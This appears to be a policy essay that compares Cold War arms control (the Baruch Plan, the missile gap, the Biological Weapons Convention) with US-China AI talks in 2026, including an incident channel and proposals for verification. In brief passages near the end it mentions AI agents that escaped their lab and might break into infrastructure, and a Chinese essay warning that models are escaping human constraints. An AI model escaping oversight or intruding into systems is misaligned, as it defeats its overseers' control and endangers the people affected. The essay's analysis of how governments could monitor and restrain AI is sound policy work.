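Less than a year after Hiroshima, America offered to give up its monopoly on the atomic bomb. The offer began as a March 1946 report by a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. The committee's consultants, led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, assumed that inspections alone would not be enough. They wanted a new UN authority to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no side would have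 them all if the system broke down. Countries could still run their own power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the consultants wrongly believed could be made unusable in a bomb.

President Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress liked, to present the plan, and Baruch toughened it. In a speech on 14 June 1946, quoted by Williams (2005), he told the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead". Andrei Gromyko presented a Soviet plan five days later.

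| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Uranium and plants** | The UN authority owns the mines and all dangerous plants | The UN authority runs only the dangerous plants and inspects or licenses the rest | National governments keep them |
| **American bombs** | America gives them up in the last stage | The same | America destroys them within three months |
| **Cheating** | Each side has plants nearby if the system fails | Swift punishment, without a Security Council veto | Each country punishes its own offenders, and the veto stays |

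Each government wanted the other to make its concessions first. Baruch insisted on a survey of Soviet resources before America gave up anything comparable, and America could keep making bombs during most of the process. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining cards, America's ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both before America decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. Gromyko's plan was no fairer, since America would have disarmed within three months with no reliable way to know whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb.

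Inspection was at least as hard to agree on. A search thorough enough to rule out a secret Soviet bomb would also have given America a list of targets, when some of its generals favoured an attack. Coe and Vaynman later described the same problem in Iraq. A better sequence of steps could have made the plan fairer, but revealing their sites would have been no safer for the Soviets.

Baruch concentrated on a less important dispute, the Security Council veto. Abolishing the veto would have changed little, because the only real way to punish a great power was war. In December 1946 ten countries voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. According to *You need to know about the Baruch plan*, the UN dissolved the commission in 1952 and the much weaker IAEA followed in 1957.

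Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan would have failed even with better diplomacy. Stalin was determined to have a bomb, many American officials wanted to keep theirs, and by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. A deal might have been easier between equally strong powers. That is discouraging for an AI agreement, because America has roughly ten times as much computing power as China. If China had to declare all its chips and data centres first, America could take the list and abandon the agreement. Having both countries declare at the same time would avoid that.

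Another reason AI may be harder to control is that nobody has identified a point at which better AI stops being useful, so a government may never feel that it has enough. By contrast, extra warheads add little once a country can survive a nuclear attack and strike back.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted in early 1959 that his country was mass-producing the missiles. American agencies had very little evidence either way, so their estimates depended heavily on assumptions. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history published by the CIA, give the forecasts from a 1960 estimate:

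| Who made the forecast | Soviet ICBMs, mid-1960 | Soviet ICBMs, mid-1961 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 35 | About 200 |
| CIA | Between the other two | Between the other two |
| Army and Navy | A few | About 50 |

All of these were too high. The highest came from the Air Force, which stood to gain the most money from a large Soviet threat.

American U-2 spy planes had photographed the Soviet test sites, but they couldn't cover most of the places where missiles might be. At the height of the controversy, President Eisenhower stopped the flights for 16 months because of Soviet complaints and hopes for arms control. In August 1960, the first fully successful Corona satellite brought back more usable photographs than all 24 U-2 flights combined. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel, also reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. The revised estimate of September 1961, printed in the State Department's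 *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, which meant that the United States was ahead and probably had been since 1959.

To be sure of this, analysts had to rule out sites they had not seen. In September 1961 they had good coverage of just over half the area where Soviet ICBM sites were most likely. The Air Force still maintained that there had been about 50 launchers that summer, or six sites with eight launchers each. If the Soviet Union had placed six sites at random, the chance that all six would be in the uncovered half was about 1 in 64. A single site would have had about an even chance of going undetected. Governments don't place missile sites at random, but the calculation shows why partial coverage can rule out a large force but not a small one. The same limit would affect monitoring of AGI development,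 where a single hidden project might be enough to matter.

The photographs calmed Washington in some ways. Bird and Bird say the new estimate gave the government its first sound basis in seven years for deciding which weapons to buy, and exposed Khrushchev's bluff during a crisis over Berlin. The estimate also removed one bad reason for racing, but the United States kept most of the weapons. It had started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes after Sputnik, and it still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

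The new estimate also confirmed that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe. American knowledge of Soviet weakness did not reassure Moscow. In October 1961 the Pentagon announced that America was well ahead, and many historians think Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba a year later partly to make up for that weakness. A later estimate published by the State Department put the number of working Soviet ICBM launchers in October 1963 at 105 to 120, close to what analysts had predicted in 1961.

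One-sided monitoring can therefore calm a race if the watching side has exaggerated the threat. If the satellites had found 200 missiles, they would have sped the race up. They also settled the question four years after the 1957 test raised it, and a government worried about AGI may have only months. Still, the United States got its answer without a treaty or Soviet permission, and without showing Moscow anything of its own.

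### A ban without inspectors

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons. The United States would destroy its stocks and keep only defensive research, whatever the Soviet Union did. This is one of the clearest cases of a great power unilaterally giving up a whole class of weapons, but Nixon's advisers didn't think he was giving up much. Germs were slow and unpredictable on a battlefield, the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and cheap biological weapons would mostly have helped weaker countries.

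The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and came into force in 1975. Members may not develop, make or keep germs and toxins as weapons, but they may work with them for peaceful and protective purposes, often with the same equipment that weapons work would require. The convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

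The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also did ordinary pharmaceutical research. By some estimates the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its height, and its factories could have made anthrax by the ton.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American intelligence agencies suspected the laboratory but couldn't prove it, and some respected American scientists found the Soviet story plausible. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had been responsible. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.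 The team calculated that the escaped spores probably weighed less than a gram, and perhaps only a few milligrams.

Western governments learned the programme's real scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. A convincing witness had taken about 15 years to appear, which is a warning for anyone relying on whistleblowers to find a secret AI project. If each person independently had a 0.5% chance of leaking per year, as assumed earlier for a hidden data centre, a secret known to 1,000 people would be 99% likely to leak within a year. But the Soviet Union kept its scientists apart, watched them and rarely let them travel, so their chances of talking were not independent and were far below 0.5%.

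American restraint didn't reassure the Soviet scientists either, because they couldn't see it. Ken Alibek, the former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote that he had assumed America was cheating too. He changed his mind after touring disused American sites in December 1991, 22 years after Nixon's announcement.

Governments spent much of the 1990s drafting inspection rules for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and expose the secrets of its biodefence laboratories and drug companies. Monitoring AI research on a few chips resembles this problem more than it resembles monitoring missiles.

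### Do valuable technologies always get built?

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that AI agents that can fully replace human workers are inevitable because they will be so useful. They think people can only choose whether to hasten this or wait for others to do it. They have chosen to hasten it through their company, Mechanize, which aims to automate the whole economy. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that societies can still influence which technologies come first. Kulveit objects that the argument treats humanity's poor coordination as permanent, even though coordination has been improving.

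Grace offers counterexamples. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Hardly anyone has tried to clone or genetically alter people, even though no treaty binds every country and some might expect to gain from it. Useful inventions can also be delayed without any opposition. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of penicillin mould in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

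AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates what people gave up in three such cases:

| Technology | Estimated value given up | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements |
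| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives in the COVID-19 pandemic | Ethics boards |

The figures are very rough, but even the low ends are large. A technology can be worth a great deal and still not get built, or get built decades late. Grace complains that people who worry about AI often treat any temporary delay as worthless. These cases support her, since 11 years without penicillin made an enormous difference to people with infections.

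It seems that none of these technologies would have let one country dominate another, which weakens the comparison with AGI a good deal. If one country cools the planet or tests a vaccine faster, other countries share the benefit. A government that leaves the work to others may lose money or lives, but it doesn't expect to lose a war. The race to AGI depends on where countries stand relative to each other, which AI Impacts' estimates don't measure.

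Weapons are a better test. *Paths Untaken*, a 2022 Verfassungsblog essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, reports that countries considered or began some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. America, Britain and the Soviet Union also gave up on radiological "death dust", and Edward Teller's design for a 10-gigaton bomb was never built. But many of the countries that went without nuclear weapons had a nuclear-armed ally, and neither superpower gave up its own nuclear weapons or had much need for Teller's bomb when it had thousands of ordinary hydrogen bombs.

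The essay also explains why AI would be hard to restrain. Governments found it easier to drop a technology when its development was long and uncertain and produced nothing to sell along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. Several competing AI companies earn billions from each step towards AGI. Of these conditions, public opinion is the most likely to change.

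These cases fit the idea that states give up weapons they don't think are worth having. Grace makes a similar point by noting that people everywhere avoid eating sand without any agreement to do so. Leaders who thought AGI would probably kill them could avoid it just as easily, but leaders who think it would make them supreme won't give it up just because many other technologies have been abandoned.

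### How much a few cases can prove

One good counterexample refutes the claim that valuable technologies always get built. Estimating how often restraint works is much harder, because nobody has a fair list of attempts at it. Maas thinks historians undercount restraint, since unbuilt weapons leave few records and people later assume they would never have worked. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need study. But a search for restraint will also pick up technologies that were dropped because they weren't good enough. The essay attributes the early decline of electric cars to drivers who thought petrol cars more masculine, though poor batteries would explain much of it.

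Four cases would settle little even if they were a fair sample. If restraint worked a third of the time, four attempts in a row would all fail about one time in five. The bomb, the Baruch Plan, the missile gap and the biological weapons programme are also not a fair sample. Historians of AI policy pick them because they are dramatic, and nearly all of them centred on America and the Soviet Union. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes over whether AGI will transform society are largely philosophical disagreements about the history of technology. If so, another historical example will rarely change anyone's mind.

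Zaidi and Dafoe treat the Baruch Plan as a single observation, and prefer to learn from how the officials reasoned than from the plan's failure. American officials often misjudged their rivals, in both directions. They overestimated Germany's progress towards a bomb and the size of the Soviet missile force, but underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would have a bomb and how large its biological weapons programme was. Anyone in Washington who is certain how advanced China's secret AI work is, or that there is none, should probably be less confident.

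## Would Washington and Beijing agree, and keep to it?

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. Their governments now have a dialogue on AI, a planned channel for reporting AI incidents and, according to the United States, an understanding that humans must be involved in military decisions. They agreed to this fairly quickly, perhaps because none of it limits what either country builds. In their published accounts, neither government offered to let the other check anything.

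### From Beijing to Washington

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) announced that the two countries would build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compared the two governments' accounts and found that they meant different things by the phrase, with Washington promoting deals and Beijing promoting a doctrine.

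Chinese scholars at Fudan University (2026) said Trump's visit to Beijing had created a more pragmatic framework for dialogue on AI, and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure what the new channels for consultation would achieve. Beijing also had reasons to talk that were unrelated to the dangers of AI. It wanted to extend the trade truce and avoid new tariffs and export controls, according to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026).

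On 20 September, four days before Xi was due at the White House, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent presented this as a channel for communication, not as anything like a treaty. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the talks excluded export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, the subject Beijing most wanted to reopen. China's official news agency listed AI among the subjects discussed but did not mention the proposal.

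Xi accepted the idea within a week. The White House published its version of the agreement in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

| | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
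| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Emergency channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| What to call the technology | Both sides will say "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

The differences are small, but the White House announced that both countries would use Trump's new name for AI, and the next day China's foreign ministry didn't use it. If the two governments can't publish the same name for the technology, they will find it much harder to agree on a definition of a training run. AI is seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list, which also includes a separate promise by the two armed forces to finish a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

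Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The definition of SI that Trump imposed on federal agencies a few days later is so broad that a broken spam filter could technically count as an SI incident.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

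Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that he wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He warned that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

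Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. According to China's official account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, 2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen coordination, prevent AI's security risks and "ensure that AI is always under human control". Trump listed super intelligence, along with farm products and energy, as a field for more cooperation. The account doesn't mention the session of the new dialogue that was due that month.

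BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but hadn't gone into a specific definition. Guardrails don't appear in the Chinese account, so the phrase probably doesn't refer to any written commitment.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He considered this one of the trip's major achievements. Later in the interview he described a narrower rule, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (both quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). A drone that picked its own targets in a battle already under way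 would break the first rule but not the second.

The Chinese account leaves out this agreement too, so Beijing has made no public promise that anyone could hold it to. Bessent's account may still be accurate, since such Chinese accounts are selective and the rule fits what Xi said about human control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the rule would work. A soldier who has two seconds to approve each target is still involved in the decision, and no satellite could show how long an army gives its soldiers to decide.

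### What is missing

The two governments published nothing in 2026 that caps chips, training runs or the abilities of a model. They did not agree to admit inspectors or declare their data centres. They plan to exchange methods for testing models, but this would not show either side the other's results. They have published no threshold for an alert, no deadline for sending one and no penalty for failing to send it.

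The next chance to add something is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. On 5 December Trump said that Xi would attend, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026) lists support for super intelligence among the summit's themes, but the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. In July, officials described the summit as mainly a backdrop for a meeting between Trump and Xi (Patrick, 2026, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*).

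Trade will probably take up much of that meeting. The two countries still have to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, and their trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027. By 5 December neither government had announced an AI proposal for Miami.

### How willing is Washington?

Trump said just after the September summit that he would rather not work with China on AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, welcomed the dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also rejected any "globalist scheme of control" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), a term that would presumably cover an international inspectorate.

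The administration also tightened its chip controls during the talks. The Commerce Department announced its rule on rented chips on 16 November, and it took effect on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Washington was thus asking Beijing to cooperate on safety while making it harder for Chinese labs to compete. From Washington's point of view this was consistent, since Greer had kept export controls out of the AI talks from the start. Bessent defended both policies after the summit, saying that American labs had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks.

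Washington also prefers voluntary arrangements with its own companies, like the accord it announced in September. But a government can't promise in a treaty that its labs will stay under a limit if it has no legal power to make them. Washington has used export controls to hold back finished models, but these would be a clumsy way to enforce a cap on research. The bills now before Congress would give it better tools.

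Some evidence suggests that the two governments might agree. The United States proposed the incident channel. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that officials were discussing safeguards while Trump was publicly rejecting them, so his remarks are not a perfect guide to what his government will sign. The leading labs, which usually cite China as the reason they can't slow down, have asked for help with coordination. Shortly before the September summit, OpenAI called on governments worldwide to set up secure channels for sharing information about threats, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

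This administration seems willing to exchange information with China but not to accept any limit that would reduce the American lead. It could change its mind after a serious accident, or if the lead shrank enough for a freeze to look attractive.

### How willing is Beijing?

Xi sounds much more willing than Trump. At the White House in September, he said both countries had the ability and the responsibility to manage AI for good and keep it under human control. *'Under human control'* (The Business Times, 2026) contrasted his call for safeguards with Trump's resistance to curbs. A few days later, China called its dialogue with the US an "important pathway" for advancing AI (*China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, The Express Tribune, 2026).

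Xi risks very little by making these statements while Trump is certain to refuse anything stronger. They also let China present itself as the responsible power to the 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, with which it formed AI partnerships in July. For the Communist Party, "human control" covers keeping AI obedient to the party as well as preventing a superintelligence from escaping, and only the second aim needs American help.

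An essay published in November is more interesting because it addressed the party. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026) appeared in Qiushi, the Communist Party's journal of theory. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. jacquesthibs quotes him in *Trump on superintelligence*, the post that described Chinese companies as taking AGI seriously but not superintelligence. If Sheehan and the post are both right, some of the party's theorists are now more worried than the people building the models.

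The party uses Qiushi to tell officials how to think, so the essay suggests that officials may now discuss losing control of AI as a serious possibility. It is weaker evidence about which agreements Beijing would sign. A government can fear superintelligence and still refuse foreign inspectors, and someone who believes in an intelligence explosion may also conclude that China must not come second. The essay would be stronger evidence if the State Council set rules for labs because of the same risk.

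Beijing could improve the poor safety record of China's labs without waiting for Washington. It could, for example, add published tests for dangerous abilities to the security assessments it already requires. This would hardly affect China's position in the race and would make Xi's appeals more believable.

Beijing may also suspect that any limit is meant to keep the United States ahead. In July, Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage, and predicted that it would tighten its controls anyway (Asia Times, 2026). Washington did tighten them. A Chinese official could reasonably ask why China should accept a cap proposed by a country that openly aims to stay ahead and won't discuss chips.

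That official would want something in return, most likely chips, which Washington has refused to negotiate over. That refusal seems to be the main obstacle to a deal at present, more than any disagreement about whether AI is dangerous.

### A third party

Britain is trying to get a wider agreement. In a speech on 30 November, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

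The American and Chinese agreements lack the independent checks that Burnham proposes. A compact could also give Beijing a way to accept such checks without seeming to give in to Washington. But Burnham hasn't explained who would do the checking or what they could see. China would be unlikely to accept British inspectors as neutral, because Britain shares intelligence with the United States. The G20 normally works by consensus, so American objections could reduce the compact to principles everyone already claims to follow.

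Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated AI law in Britain, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain isn't in a strong position to ask China and America to go first if it waits for others before regulating its own companies. Still, even a weak international agreement could get governments to agree on what counts as an AI incident, and Washington and Beijing could then use that definition.

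### Are talks worth having without limits?

Sarah Kreps told ABC News that competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together", even though neither country wants a catastrophe. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts saw no major breakthrough in September, but thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

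The incident channel is probably the most useful result so far. If the OpenAI agents that escaped in July had broken into a Chinese power company, Beijing might have mistaken the break-in for a US government attack, and a quick call through the channel could have prevented retaliation.

Beijing would have to believe the call, though. Suppose it sees a 20% chance that such a break-in was an accident, and Washington then calls to say that it was. If Washington would make that call after every accident but also after half of its deliberate attacks, Beijing should raise its estimate only to 33%. If Washington would lie about just 5% of its attacks, Beijing should raise it to 83%. A reputation for honesty therefore matters a great deal, as does evidence such as the agent's logs. A channel that carried evidence as well as messages would be a modest form of verification.

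The channel could also make a crisis worse. If America always reported its accidents, Beijing might take silence as proof of an attack, even if the American lab just hadn't noticed that its agent was missing. The channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon.

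Talks can also change what each government believes about the danger. Honest reports of accidents could bring very different estimates of it closer together. If both estimates rose above the 40% threshold in the earlier worked example, each government would prefer joint restraint to racing alone. Each would still need to know that the other was holding back, which talks alone cannot establish. Each would also have a reason to exaggerate its accidents to frighten the other into slowing down.

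Exchanging testing methods could help too, most obviously by improving the weak tests at Chinese labs. The United States would lose little by sharing its methods, since a description of how to test a model for hacking ability doesn't help anyone build a better model. The two governments would also need shared tests before they could agree on a limit based on what models can do.

Governments might treat the talks as a substitute for doing more, holding cordial meetings twice a year while the labs automate their research. That risk is a good reason to ask both governments for commitments with deadlines, but not to cancel the talks.

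### Would a deal last?

The relationship now depends heavily on two men. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump's term ends in January 2029. A treaty that bound his successor would need 67 votes in the Senate. A less formal agreement would be easier to sign, but the next president could easily drop it.

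The talks could end much sooner than that. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the chip rule, the unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington to test the new goodwill. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump to "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan to avoid major setbacks, and China has already broken off nuclear talks because of American arms sales to the island. An AI agreement would be safer if both governments promised to keep the incident channel open during other disputes, since they would need it most in a crisis over Taiwan.

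Beijing can bind its labs faster than Washington can, because no independent court or legislature can block it. But outsiders would find it harder to tell whether it had done so. American companies leak, publish and sue, which gives China some idea of whether they are obeying a rule. A Chinese promise would need more inspection to be equally believable, and Beijing is probably less willing than Washington to allow it.

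### Signs of a move towards checks

The easiest step would be for the two governments to publish what counts as an incident and how many hours each side has to report it. This would not set either country back in the race. If they haven't done so by the middle of 2027, it will be hard to believe that they are close to agreeing on anything more demanding.

An embarrassing alert would be better evidence. If Beijing told Washington about an escaped Chinese AI agent before American intelligence found out, it would show that Chinese officials valued the channel more than their pride. Outsiders might never hear about the alert, but American negotiators would, and it could affect what they offered next.

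Each government could also give up something it has so far protected. Washington could put chip exports on the agenda, and Beijing could declare its largest data centres and how many chips they hold. Spending would also be informative, because a government that trains inspectors and pays for verification research expects to use them, or at least wants to be able to.

A trial inspection would be the clearest sign that Washington and Beijing might agree. In 1988, American scientists measured a nuclear explosion at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, and Soviet scientists measured one in Nevada. Two years later, a treaty limiting the size of nuclear tests, which the two governments had signed in 1974, came into force. A trial for AI could involve just one data centre in each country, with older chips and no secret work, where visitors from the other side could count the hardware and check a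 training run that both sides had agreed on beforehand.
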